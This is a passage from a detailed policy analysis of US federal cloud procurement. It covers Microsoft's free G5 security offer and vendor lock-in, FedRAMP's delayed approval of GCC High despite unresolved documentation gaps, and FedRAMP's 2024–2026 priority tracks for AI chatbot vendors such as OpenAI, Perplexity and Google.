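ProPublica's account depends heavily on former insiders. The most useful independent evidence of the same mechanism is in GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2024). Auditors interviewed officials at six randomly selected agencies and looked at 11 of their cloud projects. Five of the six agencies had run into restrictive software licenses. Vendors made three agencies repurchase licenses they already owned in order to use them in the cloud. Two faced extra fees for running a vendor's software on another company's cloud, and at three a vendor required or encouraged the agency to use its own cloud.

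Officials also described lock-in caused by how their agencies had configured their software, not by any contract term. The software was set up to work with one large cloud provider, and the officials said that reconfiguring it for another would be "cost prohibitive". Microsoft's consultants did this kind of configuration work in 2021.

All five agencies that encountered restrictions had contracts with several cloud providers, but having several providers does little to help with systems already built, as the Navy found with Azure.

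GAO did not name the vendors, so its findings cannot confirm anything about Microsoft. The agencies told the auditors that restrictive licenses had not been a significant problem. They may be right, but those that reported paying more could not say how much more, and none of the six had fully assigned responsibility for watching for such terms. GAO recommended that each agency do so, but the Justice Department disagreed.

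An earlier GAO audit of the Pentagon, *DOD Software Licenses* (2023), describes a practice closer to the G5 case. Officials told the auditors that one vendor had bundled frequently used software with other products and sold it only at the bundled price. But four of the six projects audited reported no effects from restrictive licenses, perhaps because they had built their software in the cloud from the start.

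The trade group NetChoice (2023), an interested party, made a cruder estimate. It calculated that the government paid $112 million more for Microsoft Office than Google Workspace would have cost, to avoid the "perceived" cost of switching. If officials overestimate that cost, an incumbent can charge a higher premium than the real cost of switching would justify.

### Security and dependence

Federal purchasing is slow, and the offer gave agencies stronger protection while they arranged longer-term contracts. Faehl said Microsoft's only goal was to meet an urgent government request, and that agencies remained free to use other vendors.

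But the offer made the government more dependent on a company whose flaws had helped cause the original breach. In 2023 Chinese hackers exploited Microsoft's security lapses to read the email of senior US officials. The federal Cyber Safety Review Board blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft and urged the company to overhaul its security culture. In May 2024 Wyden and Senator Eric Schmitt criticized the Pentagon for deepening its dependence on Microsoft instead of spreading its security work across several vendors.

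Smith told a House committee the next month that public-sector customers "don't want to switch" and wanted Microsoft to get security right. Ryan Triplette, who runs a coalition that campaigns against restrictive licensing, quotes the remark in a CyberScoop opinion piece, *Microsoft's software licensing playbook is a national security risk*, and replies that customers have no practical way to switch. Microsoft promised to put security first after the board's criticism, so public pressure had some effect even where the threat of leaving was weak.

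The same week as that hearing, Microsoft offered rural hospitals a free year of the private-sector equivalent of G5. In 2026 ProPublica compared the 2021 offer to the one-dollar deals that AI companies have since used to reach federal agencies.

### The law on free services

Federal law limits free work for the government, but the reasons have little to do with competition. The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *31 USC 1342*, forbids officials to accept "voluntary services" except in emergencies that threaten life or property. GAO has explained that the rule exists to stop agencies from forcing Congress to pay volunteers who later send a bill. In 1947 GAO therefore allowed what became known as gratuitous services. According to GAO, an agency may accept these if the donor signs an agreement in advance that it expects no payment and waives any future claim to it.

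Microsoft signed such agreements for its consultants but provided the software as a "100% discount" on contracts that agencies already had. The voluntary-services rule probably did not apply to the software. GAO said in 2008 that the rule covers services, not property, and that it had never ruled on a free contract for property. A software subscription isn't clearly a service or property, but a discount on an existing contract may avoid the question.

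Microsoft could meet the test for gratuitous services while fully expecting to earn money from the gift. The test concerns whether the donor might later charge for the free work, not whether that work will decide who gets next year's contract.

The lawyers ProPublica consulted all disliked the arrangement but disagreed about whether it broke the law. Eve Lyon, a federal procurement attorney for four decades, suggested that the agreements might make it technically legal. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said that free services let agencies bypass competition and then locked them in, and proposed that the government consider restricting them for IT. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, argued that the offer might violate the ban on gratuities, which bars federal employees from accepting anything of value from a company seeking government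 business. Nagle compared the offer to a carmaker lending an agency a free fleet for a year in the hope of selling it the cars, but knew of no case that had applied the ban in this way.

Antitrust law is stricter with dominant firms. Christopher Sagers, an antitrust professor at Cleveland State University, thought Microsoft might have illegally excluded competitors because, before rivals had a chance to compete, it made its product hard to remove.

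Microsoft denies this and says it designed the offer to avoid antitrust concerns. It first told ProPublica that the White House had reviewed the deal and made sure everything was proper. Tim Wu, then President Biden's competition adviser, described a short, informal phone call in which he made clear to Smith that the White House had no power to give antitrust approval. Microsoft then withdrew its first account and said it had never asked for formal approval.

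The White House, which had once promoted the offer, told ProPublica that Microsoft alone was responsible for it and that each agency had decided for itself whether to accept. Any one agency could reasonably accept a free upgrade, but by these accounts no office considered how the agencies' combined decisions would affect competition among vendors across the government.

### The antitrust inquiry

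The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft in late 2024, after more than a year of informal interviews with the company's competitors and business partners, according to Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024). One focus was Microsoft's bundling of Office with security and cloud services, as ProPublica reported that December. Another was Entra ID, the Microsoft product that checks whether a user may log on. A person familiar with the inquiry said the FTC saw the growth of Microsoft's federal sales despite the hacks as a sign of too much market power.

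The investigation continued after the change of administration. Fortune (2025) reported that the new FTC chair, Andrew Ferguson, had made investigating the technology sector the highest priority. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the FTC had sent legal demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. The FTC asked whether Microsoft makes Windows and Office harder to use on other companies' clouds, and how it bundles AI, security and identity software into its main products.

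It is unclear whether the inquiry will reach the 2021 offer. Feiner (2026), in *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target*, reported in June that the topics from the demands disclosed to The Verge did not include government contracts or cybersecurity. That seems inconsistent with Bloomberg's account of questions about security bundling, but the two outlets relied on different anonymous sources and neither published a full demand. William Kovacic, a former FTC chair, told Feiner that this kind of information gathering usually happens early in an investigation. The FTC's two commissioners, both Republicans, could end the investigation without announcing it.

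By then the first Pentagon offices to renew had been paying for G5 for up to four years. A ruling against bundling could change the terms of their next contracts, but the offices would still have to pay to reinstall the products they had removed.

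## Microsoft GCC High: a security approval that followed adoption, 2020 to 2024

Microsoft's free upgrades brought its security tools into agencies before officials had agreed to pay for them. Another Microsoft product, Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), spread through agencies before the government had finished checking its security. It is a version of Office 365 for unclassified data at FedRAMP's most sensitive level, High, and includes email, file storage and Teams, Microsoft's program for meetings and chat.

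FedRAMP began reviewing GCC High in April 2020. It approved the product in December 2024, although its reviewers had written that they lacked confidence in assessing its overall security. Most of what the public knows about the review comes from a ProPublica investigation published in March 2026, which drew on internal FedRAMP memos, emails and meeting minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

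### The Justice Department goes first

GCC High reached FedRAMP's final check through a sponsoring agency, the Justice Department. Some department officials worried about who might see court and law enforcement records in the cloud, and department rules allowed only US citizens to work on its IT systems without a waiver. The department's IT specialists believed GCC High could meet those needs. An outside assessor hired by Microsoft examined the product, and the department then did its own evaluation. In early 2020 Melinda Rogers, the deputy chief information officer, authorized GCC High and soon deployed it across the department.

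Her decision also put GCC High on the FedRAMP Marketplace as "in process". Companies and agencies shop from this list, so the entry worked as free advertising. FedRAMP's rules let other agencies start using the product during the final check.

A vendor can advertise a security level before the review for it is finished. In October 2020, relying on an assessor's report, Microsoft announced in *Office 365 Government GCC is now FedRAMP High* (Veney, 2020) that GCC, the cheaper version of its government cloud, had reached the High level. In July 2026, FedRAMP still listed GCC at that level as "in process", with no agency authorizations.

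### What the reviewers asked for

The final check should have been short, because the assessor and the Justice Department had applied the same requirements. But GAO had found that some agency reviews were poor and that FedRAMP had approved many of them with details missing, so FedRAMP's reviewers had begun to check more closely.

The reviewers asked Microsoft for data flow diagrams, which show how data moves between servers and where it is protected. FedRAMP requires companies to encrypt data in transit so that someone who intercepts it can't read it. Servers often have to decrypt data to work on it and then encrypt it again, and an attacker may be able to read it in between. A reviewer who doesn't know where this happens can't judge whether the encryption adequately protects the data.

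The reviewers wanted a diagram for each service in GCC High. Microsoft said this was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service, as a minimum test. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where data is encrypted and decrypted along its route. FedRAMP then supplied a template showing the detail it wanted, but Microsoft's diagrams never reached that level, and one former reviewer said the team "never got past Exchange."

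John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with the government on the review, blamed FedRAMP. He said there was no standard for the diagrams, so something was always missing, and he called the requests a "rock fetching exercise". A Microsoft spokesperson said the confusion arose because companies had to guess how much detail to show, not because they were unwilling to be open.

FedRAMP could have helped by publishing a standard, but the template showed roughly what to draw, and members of the FedRAMP team said Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail. Two people who had helped build Microsoft's federal cloud services gave another explanation, that Microsoft's own engineers had struggled to map its products. People familiar with the technology attributed this difficulty to decades-old code. Microsoft rejects a reviewer's comparison of its system to spaghetti, but it agrees that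 separating and securing its older systems is continuous work. It makes little difference to a buyer whether a company is unwilling or unable to produce such a map.

### Assessors who work for the vendor

A vendor hires and pays the firm that assesses its product, so an assessor that writes a harsh report may lose a client. FedRAMP knew this and encouraged assessors to tell its reviewers privately about problems they were unwilling to raise with the client or put in an official report.

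A former reviewer says that GCC High's first assessor, Coalfire, and its replacement, Kratos, both warned privately in 2020 that it was difficult or impossible to get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully examine, and says Microsoft submitted all the diagrams that FedRAMP's rules required. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's written questions. Microsoft says it knows of no private warnings.

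The former reviewer is anonymous, so the firms' private remarks are hard to confirm. But Kratos confirms that FedRAMP placed it on a corrective action plan, which can lead to a firm losing its accreditation. FedRAMP thought Kratos should push Microsoft harder. Kratos disagreed, but gave some of its assessors more training.

The General Services Administration told ProPublica that paying assessors this way creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional expectations. It said an assessor should report problems as formal findings so the company can fix them. Private warnings also reach only FedRAMP. An agency deciding whether to use GCC High would have read the official assessment, in which Kratos recommended the product.

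### A refusal that did not last

The Chinese hackers who read senior officials' email in 2023 had broken into GCC, which FedRAMP had approved. That summer the White House's chief information security officer, Chris DeRusha, called FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, for a briefing. Conrad came away believing that FedRAMP had to hold Microsoft to the same standards as everyone else and that the White House would support FedRAMP in doing so.

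In October 2023 Conrad told Microsoft that FedRAMP was ending the review. After 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions with the company, FedRAMP's staff still lacked the diagrams. Microsoft would have to start again if it wanted approval. A reviewer told Justice officials that the team had found a problem each time it managed to see inside a closed part of the system.

Bergin asked the Justice Department to use its influence, according to a Justice official. At a meeting in Washington that December, Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, sat next to Bergin and criticized FedRAMP's work. Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the Justice Department and the assessor, since FedRAMP itself approves the assessors. His argument is unpersuasive because, of the three organizations, only FedRAMP had no stake in the product. Microsoft was paying the assessor,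 and the Justice Department had used GCC High for more than three years.

Justice officials had reasons to want the approval. Without it, Rogers would have carried the blame for any serious breach. Leaving GCC High would have been expensive and technically difficult, and the department considered the cloud an improvement on the government's old data centers. Rogers maintains that FedRAMP wrongly dismissed her staff's extensive evaluation. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says the hiring was unrelated to her decisions on GCC High.

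### Defense contractors and "equivalency"

GCC High had meanwhile spread to weapons makers, including Boeing. The Pentagon requires its contractors to keep sensitive data only in cloud services that FedRAMP has approved at the Moderate level or above, or that can show "equivalency". In an April 2024 Microsoft post for these customers, *Support for FedRAMP in Microsoft 365 Government (GCC High)*, Wakeman (2024) advertised GCC High as equivalent to FedRAMP High. Wakeman cited Kratos's assessment and named the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security and the Treasury and the FBI among the agencies that had authorized GCC High.

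Wakeman explained that equivalency involves every step toward an agency's authorization except the review by FedRAMP's office, so the Pentagon's test left out the one step that GCC High had not passed. Six months after Conrad told Microsoft to start over, the post described the company as finishing that review and dealing with "outstanding administrative concerns".

Contractors still had a reason to want full approval. Under the Pentagon's rules, auditors would ask them for the security evidence on any service FedRAMP had not authorized, as Salmon (2024) told Microsoft's customers in *Got a FedRAMP Equivalency Body of Evidence?* Some contractors feared that using GCC High put their contracts at risk, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the delay.

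### The approval of December 2024

In the summer of 2024 FedRAMP got a new permanent director, Pete Waterman, who restarted the review with a new team. The team set aside the argument over diagrams and tried to examine Microsoft's evidence directly, but it got through only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams. It found fundamental problems in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly Microsoft fixed them, and it wrote that poor documentation made it hard for anyone to judge the risk.

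The same summary said FedRAMP should approve the product anyway, because refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H" and the team considered approval with conditions a "better value". FedRAMP approved GCC High on December 26, 2024, and attached a report that described the deficiencies and noted unknown risks. In the report, it urged agencies to study the package carefully and take questions to Microsoft.

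Microsoft says it never received the team's criticisms and has met the conditions. When ProPublica read the findings to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning". Lorimer (2026) replied for Microsoft in *Built on Trust* on the day ProPublica's article appeared, saying that the reporting was flawed, that GCC High had passed an exhaustive technical review, and that FedRAMP approvals normally come with a plan for fixing remaining problems. Former officials agree that conditions are common, but say it was unusual to approve a product when the team had been unable to examine most of it.

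### Why refusal had become expensive

Early use of a product can change a reviewer's decision, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose reviewers can't verify a product's security, and estimate that the extra risk costs each agency using it $1 million a year. A rival product is just as useful, costs the same and has complete paperwork. Before any agency has installed the first product, refusing it costs nothing, so the reviewers should refuse. Once an agency has moved its email to it, switching to the rival costs, say, $5 million. Over three years, refusal would avoid $3 million of risk but cost $5 million, so approval is cheaper, even though nobody has learned anything reassuring about the product.

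The number of agencies does not change this calculation, because the risk and the cost of moving both grow with it. It matters more politically, since each new user is another organization that will complain about a refusal. A refusal would also cause immediate disruption, which agencies would blame on FedRAMP, whereas reviewers said they could not quantify the risk.

FedRAMP had other reasons to compromise. FedRAMP (2025) reported that nearly 90 services were waiting at the start of fiscal year 2025, and that by December clearing them had become its overriding priority. Its board had also agreed that the final review should give agencies enough information to weigh the risks, not try to eliminate all risk. But GCC High's reviewers had written that missing documentation impaired agencies' ability to make informed decisions, so the product seems to have fallen short of even this narrower goal.

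The approval is defensible because agencies had authorized GCC High themselves, and several would probably have kept it after a refusal, without the conditions and the warning that came with approval. But the same argument applies to any product that agencies install early. A firm deadline for the diagrams in 2020, with no new users until Microsoft met it, would have been much easier to enforce than a refusal in 2024.

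### How a weak review spreads

The Justice Department's authorization signaled to other agencies that GCC High met federal standards. Agencies that relied on it without checking for themselves inherited any gaps in the department's review, and many agencies lack the staff for a review of their own.

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain government cloud systems, supervised by US-based "digital escorts" who often had less technical skill. The arrangement covered GCC High, despite the Justice Department's citizenship rule. A Justice employee said officials learned of it from the news. Microsoft acknowledged that the security plan it gave the department did not mention foreign engineers, but said it had told Justice officials about them before 2020. Microsoft has since stopped the practice for government systems. Amazon and Oracle told ProPublica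 that they use no staff in China for federal customers, and Google said its staff meet the government's location and citizenship rules.

Formal reuse seems to have been limited. FedRAMP's Marketplace lists only four agency authorization letters for GCC High, matching the number of agencies Wakeman named in 2024. The letters may undercount its use, and they exclude defense contractors. If the figure is roughly right, though, a few large users were enough to make refusal look too damaging.

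Approval also makes it harder for later agencies to investigate, because FedRAMP's rules now limit what they can demand from an approved vendor. Those limits are in tension with a warning that agencies should take their questions to Microsoft.

An approved vendor can also add new products under an existing authorization. In August 2024, while GCC High was still under review, *Azure OpenAI Service is FedRAMP High* (Narloch, 2024) announced that agencies could use OpenAI's models through Azure Government, a separate Microsoft cloud that already had High approval. An AI company without an approved host would have had to take its own product through the whole approval process.

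### Fewer people to enforce the conditions

FedRAMP lost most of its workforce within months of approving GCC High. According to MeriTalk's *Program Shrinking to Core Feds, Monitoring Meetings Canceled*, it had about 80 contractors in late 2024, and by March 2025 that number was heading to zero, largely because their contracts had expired. About 18 federal employees remained, up from fewer than ten a year earlier. FedRAMP also began to cancel its monthly continuous-monitoring meetings with approved companies. *FedRAMP 20x Initiative Promises Major Changes for Federal Cloud Service Providers* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes FedRAMP as saying it had stopped "nearly all other previously discussed work" to concentrate on efficiency.

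According to ProPublica, FedRAMP was an early target of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, and its annual budget is $10 million, the lowest in a decade. Part of the budget decline began earlier, when FedRAMP used up money from a 2021 pandemic relief law. It entered fiscal year 2026 with nearly ten unfilled posts and a federal hiring freeze.

The approval came before the cuts, so they can't explain it, but they do affect how far its conditions can be relied on. Authorizations rose as the staff shrank. GSA (2025) reported 114 by July of fiscal year 2025, more than double the previous year's total. Some former staff call FedRAMP a rubber stamp. Its defenders can point to the 20x process, which should need fewer people.

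The General Services Administration told ProPublica that FedRAMP has stronger oversight than it did in 2020 and that its role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". The agency did not answer questions about GCC High. A White House memorandum from the summer of 2024 described a broader role, in which FedRAMP should be able to review companies' systems rigorously and validate how they encrypt data. Eric Mill, who co-wrote the memorandum, argues that people expect FedRAMP to protect their data.

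### What followed the 2023 intrusion

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a separate panel of officials and private experts convened by the Department of Homeland Security, examined Microsoft's security after the 2023 hack in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). It found that the hackers had used a stolen digital key to forge the credentials that let users into their email. The key, which Microsoft created in 2016 and should have retired in 2021, was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw made Microsoft's systems accept it for government and business accounts too. The hackers reached the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organizations and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

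The board faulted Microsoft's security culture and found that other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft did not know how the hackers had obtained the key, but in September 2023 it published a probable explanation that it soon realized it could not support. It corrected the statement only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

The State Department caught the hackers because it paid for G5, a Microsoft license that included a log of who had opened which mailbox. Microsoft had given agencies this expensive license free for a year in 2021. British victims without such a log could not check Microsoft's account of earlier activity. The case supports both Microsoft's claim that the tools worked and the complaint that it charged extra for basic security. The board urged cloud companies to provide these logs free and noted that Microsoft had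 recently stopped charging for detailed logging.

Microsoft also revoked the key, replaced others, repaired the flaw and started a company-wide security program, the Secure Future Initiative. Rob Joyce, a board member from the NSA, credited the company with a significant effort to improve (Joyce 2024, in *Cyber Safety Review Board*). The older software still has security problems. Dudley (2026) reported for ProPublica that an AI model from Anthropic found 90 critical bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing software, in April 2026 alone. A manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to fix them. A model that good at finding bugs would probably find many in other companies' software too.

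The board recommended that FedRAMP periodically review old approvals and conduct special reviews after serious incidents. It also found that federal requirements did not consistently include sound handling of keys, so a stricter FedRAMP review of the usual kind might not have prevented this hack.

FedRAMP (2026) has since called the monthly vulnerability scans that most older services rely on insufficient, and set stricter rules that take effect on December 7, 2026. It will revoke the approval of any service that does not follow them by March 7, 2027. In July 2026 it named ten services, none of them Microsoft's, that faced revocation because their owners had not answered its emails. The threat is probably weaker for GCC High, because revoking its approval would cause the disruption that FedRAMP granted it to avoid.

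### Did agencies buy less?

No public figures isolate federal spending on Microsoft's government cloud before and after the hack, but the available evidence suggests continued growth. Wakeman counted authorizations of GCC, the version the hackers entered, from more than 30 agencies in 2024. FedRAMP's *Microsoft 365 Government Community Cloud & Supporting Services* listing showed 97 in 2026. The two counts may use different methods, and an old authorization can stay on the list after an agency cuts its spending. FedRAMP's list of services authorized by the Justice Department still included GCC High in 2026. Microsoft is also expanding what it sells in GCC High, and planned to make Fabric, its data analysis platform, generally available there from October (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft Fabric reaches the US government cloud, with general availability from October*).

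## FedRAMP's priority queues for AI services, 2024 to 2026

GCC High spent more than four years in FedRAMP's review. By the time the review ended, AI companies were also seeking approval, and FedRAMP had a plan to review some of them before other vendors. FedRAMP dropped that plan in early 2025 and adopted another that August. Vendors reviewed first can win customers while their rivals wait, so the rules for choosing them affect which companies agencies may later find hard to leave.

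### Twelve places near the front

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for faster security approval of generative AI. FedRAMP responded with the Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework, drafted in January 2024 and finished that June. The final version covered four kinds of service: chatbots, tools that write or debug code, image generators, and programming interfaces that let developers build any of these into other software. FedRAMP would first move as many as three services of each kind near the front of its queue, according to Nextgov's *FedRAMP unveils new framework for prioritizing emerging tech*. All other applicants would go back to the ordinary queue.

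FedRAMP justified limiting how many products get priority in its draft *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024), arguing that a priority process "should exclude more candidates than it includes" and loses its benefit if too many products qualify. After more than 200 public comments, FedRAMP kept the limit but reserved the right to raise it if agencies wanted more, according to GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024).

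Priority shortened only the wait before FedRAMP's review began. The review would take as long as it would for any similar product, and the vendor still had to hire an assessor and agree on a route to approval, which usually meant finding a sponsoring agency.

In October 2024, about when the first priority services would have entered the queue, nearly 90 services were waiting and FedRAMP planned to finish 50 in the coming year. At that pace, a service at the back of the queue would have waited almost 22 months. Moving twelve services to the front would have spared them nearly all of that wait and delayed each of the others by about three months. Priority doesn't reduce the total time vendors spend waiting unless reviewers also work faster.

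### How FedRAMP scored demand

If more than three vendors of one kind applied, FedRAMP would choose those with the most demand from government. FedRAMP's *Emerging Technologies Prioritization Criteria and Guidance* (2024) gives the formula. A vendor got 1 point for each federal agency that was a current customer, with no limit. It got half a point for each of up to four indirect customers, meaning approved cloud services that included the vendor's product. It also got a quarter of a point for each of up to eight potential customers, such as an agency that had asked for bids or a state government that used the product. A vendor needed at least 3 points and at least one current customer to qualify.

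A newcomer with one agency could therefore score at most

1 + (4 × 0.5) + (8 × 0.25) = 5.

A vendor with six agencies had 6 points from those agencies alone and could reach 10. If three such vendors applied for the three chatbot places, a newcomer could not have won a place, however many other agencies were interested in it. A newcomer that no approved cloud service used could not count on indirect customers, so with one agency it needed all eight potential customers to reach the minimum of 3.

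FedRAMP softened the rule for smaller companies. An agency counted as a current customer if it was willing to work with the vendor on an authorization, even if it had not bought anything yet. Several contracts with one agency counted once, so a large supplier could not gain points by winning more contracts with the same agency. Separate agencies within a department still counted separately.

Ranking by demand makes sense when reviewers are scarce, because an hour spent on a product that ten agencies want does more good than an hour spent on a product that only one wants. But the vendors with the most agency customers in 2024 included those that had reached agencies early, for instance through an approved cloud, so the formula would have given them a further advantage in the review queue. The public comments seem to have strengthened this effect, since GSA said it had adjusted the formula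 to focus on current demand, "not just future demand."

### A framework that apparently chose no one

The first round of applications closed at the end of August 2024, and GSA said it would announce its first decisions in September. FedRAMP later switched from fixed rounds to rolling applications. President Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office in January 2025, and FedRAMP removed the framework from its website on January 28.

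No service appears to have received priority in those seven months. FedScoop's *Trump administration scraps AI-focused framework for FedRAMP* (2025) reported the end of the program without naming any prioritized service, and FedRAMP does not seem to have announced one. FedRAMP could have chosen services without publishing their names, but a vendor with priority would have had good reason to advertise it. The formula therefore has no track record and is useful mainly as evidence of how officials thought about who should go first.

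Agencies still got AI models through clouds that FedRAMP had already approved. OpenAI sold through Microsoft, and Anthropic sold through Amazon and Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government contracts. In August 2025, none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI had its own approval, according to FedScoop's *The government wants to fast-track security reviews for AI companies*.

### The 20x process

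In March 2025 GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a more automated route due to replace Rev5. Rev5 vendors describe their security controls in long documents, while 20x vendors report on Key Security Indicators, which are security outcomes that software can check. For example, instead of writing a paragraph about how its engineers log in, a 20x vendor might supply a program that regularly checks whether every engineer's account uses two-factor login. An independent assessor still examines the evidence. From January 2027 that assessment must cover every indicator each year, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity's Platform as Class C Certified* (2026).

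Vendors using FedRAMP 20x also don't need a sponsoring agency. OpenAI had discussed sponsorship with USAID, the foreign aid agency, but the Trump administration mostly closed USAID in early 2025, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*. Under the old process, OpenAI would have needed another sponsor.

FedRAMP tried out 20x at the Low level first. Any vendor could submit a package between May 30 and August 18, 2025, and 26 did, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. The largest group made software for managing compliance. FedRAMP found that the submissions ranged from extremely high quality to "terribly confusing". It had reviewed 13 by the end of September, before a government shutdown stopped its meetings with vendors for six weeks.

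### The second fast track

On August 12, 2025, the Chief Information Officers Council, a group of federal agencies' technology heads, urgently asked FedRAMP to prioritize chatbots for federal workers. OpenAI and Anthropic had just offered agencies their chatbots for a dollar, but few agencies could use them with government data until someone approved their security. FedScoop wrote that the low price seemed like a dare to officials to approve the products quickly.

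FedRAMP opened an AI priority track on August 18, just as the open pilot stopped taking packages. FedRAMP (2025) set five conditions. A service had to offer features large organizations need, such as single sign-on, and keep customer data separate. It had to show demand from at least five of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, or have a recommendation from the council. It also had to be for sale on the Multiple Award Schedule and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

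The new track had no limit on numbers, so it was more generous than the 2024 framework to a fourth or fifth large chatbot maker, but it was stricter for small companies. A vendor with one agency customer could have qualified in 2024, even if it then lost out to bigger applicants. In 2025 it needed four more agencies or the council's support. The criteria do not define demand, so letters of interest may have been enough.

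Accepted vendors could submit at any time and would get extra help beforehand. Once a product was approved, FedRAMP and its board would help to "encourage adoption". Later that year, in a letter to the board, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, offered to have reviewers walk agency officials through the security packages. FedRAMP (2025) also said it would act as the assessor itself, for the first time. Vendors would therefore not pay their own assessors, a practice that had caused problems in the review of GCC High. But the same office would now test the products, approve them and help agencies adopt them, while the White House budget office expected agencies to take up such tools rapidly.

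### Who got through, and when

OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise entered first, on September 2, 2025. Perplexity, an AI search company whose product runs on several firms' models, came second. FedScoop's *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization* (2025) reported its entry on November 19, the day GSA announced a contract with the company. By December 10, FedRAMP counted three qualifying services but did not name them. The third was almost certainly Google's Gemini for Government, because Fast Company's *OpenAI, Google, and Perplexity near approval to host AI directly* (2026) later named those as the three companies close to approval.

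| Service | Entered priority track | Low (Class B) | Moderate (Class C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | September 2, 2025 | January 9, 2026 | April 27, 2026 (pilot) |
| Perplexity Enterprise | November 19, 2025 | February 1, 2026 | October 28, 2026 (full) |
| Gemini for Government | Between November 19 and December 10, 2025 | January 21, 2026 | None through 20x by early November 2026 |
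| Vendors without priority | Not applicable | Could apply from August 31, 2026 | Could apply from August 31, 2026 |

The dates for Low approval come from the FedRAMP Marketplace listings for OpenAI, *Gemini for Government* and *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*. They may be a few weeks too early, because Fast Company reported on February 19 that all three were still "on the verge" of Low approval. OpenAI's listing now shows Moderate status, but its date, January 9, fits the Low approval that FedRAMP expected that month.

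By these dates, ChatGPT's approval took a little over four months, including six weeks during the shutdown, instead of the planned two. Perplexity's took about ten and a half weeks, and Gemini's took between six and nine. GSA's deputy administrator, Stephen Ehikian, had promised that 20x would cut approval from months to "a few weeks". That proved optimistic, but all three approvals were far quicker than the two to three years a newcomer could expect in late 2024.

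Moderate approval matters more because it covers more of the data that agencies handle. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that ChatGPT Enterprise and its programming interface had reached that level. The approval gave agencies access to GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's most powerful model, and a reusable security package. Perplexity followed six months later under the final 2026 rules instead of the pilot's. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, reported that Perplexity was the first company to earn a full 20x certification at that level. The certification allows GSA and the Department of Agriculture to use Perplexity's product.

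### How long the head start lasted

The open pilot stopped taking new packages in mid-August 2025, and FedRAMP did not open 20x to everyone at Low and Moderate until August 31, 2026. For a little over a year, a chatbot maker that had missed the pilot could enter 20x only through the priority track. ChatGPT received its Low approval nearly eight months before the general opening and its Moderate approval four months before.

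From November 2025 to March 2026, FedRAMP ran a second pilot to test 20x at the Moderate level. It limited this pilot to vendors that had passed the first one, AI services with priority, and services it considered critical, such as compliance tools (FedRAMP, 2026). Fourteen qualified. A chatbot maker that had neither priority nor a place in the first pilot was therefore excluded from the second as well.

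The Rev5 route stayed open to everyone. By July 2025 it had fewer than 15 services waiting, and FedRAMP usually reviewed one in under five weeks (FedRAMP, 2025), so moving to the front of the queue no longer saved much time. The priority track still helped its members because they could enter without a sponsor, while other chatbot makers had to find one.

How much this matters depends on how many agencies chose a chatbot during the head start. If agencies made their first choice at an even pace over 2026 and 2027, about a third would have made it after ChatGPT's Low approval but before other vendors could apply. The share would be larger if the one-dollar offers and FedRAMP's help with adoption led agencies to choose sooner. First choices mattered a lot in Greenstein's mainframe study, but it is unclear whether chatbots are as hard to replace. An agency that uses one only for drafting letters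 could probably switch to another in weeks.

The Marketplace shows little sign that agencies rushed to the first vendor. In the latest listings, ChatGPT, which was first in the queue, had one agency authorization, Gemini had two, and Perplexity had three. FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot services widely but that it lacks the data to show this. Without public reuse figures, outsiders can't check whether the head start brought in customers.

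### Routes around the queue

Vendors without priority could still reach agencies by using another company's approval. Anthropic's own listing was not yet certified in the fall of 2026, and its main business product, Claude Enterprise, lacked FedRAMP approval. But Anthropic told customers they could use Claude at the High level through a separate government version or through Amazon's and Google's clouds. In May 2026, Second Front, which runs an approved hosting platform, announced that the AI company Cohere had reached High through that platform (Second Front, 2026).

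Both routes gave agencies a higher security level than ChatGPT's direct approval did. Google also had such a route. Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* lists Gemini for Government at High under the company's existing cloud approval, so Google probably needed the priority track least of the three vendors that used it.

The track therefore widened the lead of OpenAI, Perplexity and Google over AI companies that wanted an approval of their own. It also weakened the older lead of the cloud companies by reducing OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, which had been its route to government customers. An agency can buy ChatGPT from OpenAI without choosing a cloud provider, while one that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud must also deal with Amazon and may have to redo some of the work if it later moves to another cloud, even if it keeps the same model.

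Since August 31 the gap between the first AI vendors and the rest has probably begun to narrow. Will reported in November that nearly 100 products had started the 20x process, including some by Anthropic and the network equipment maker Cisco. Very few vendors had finished it, however. The only full 20x certifications were Perplexity's and seven at the entry level, Class A.

### The case for letting some go first

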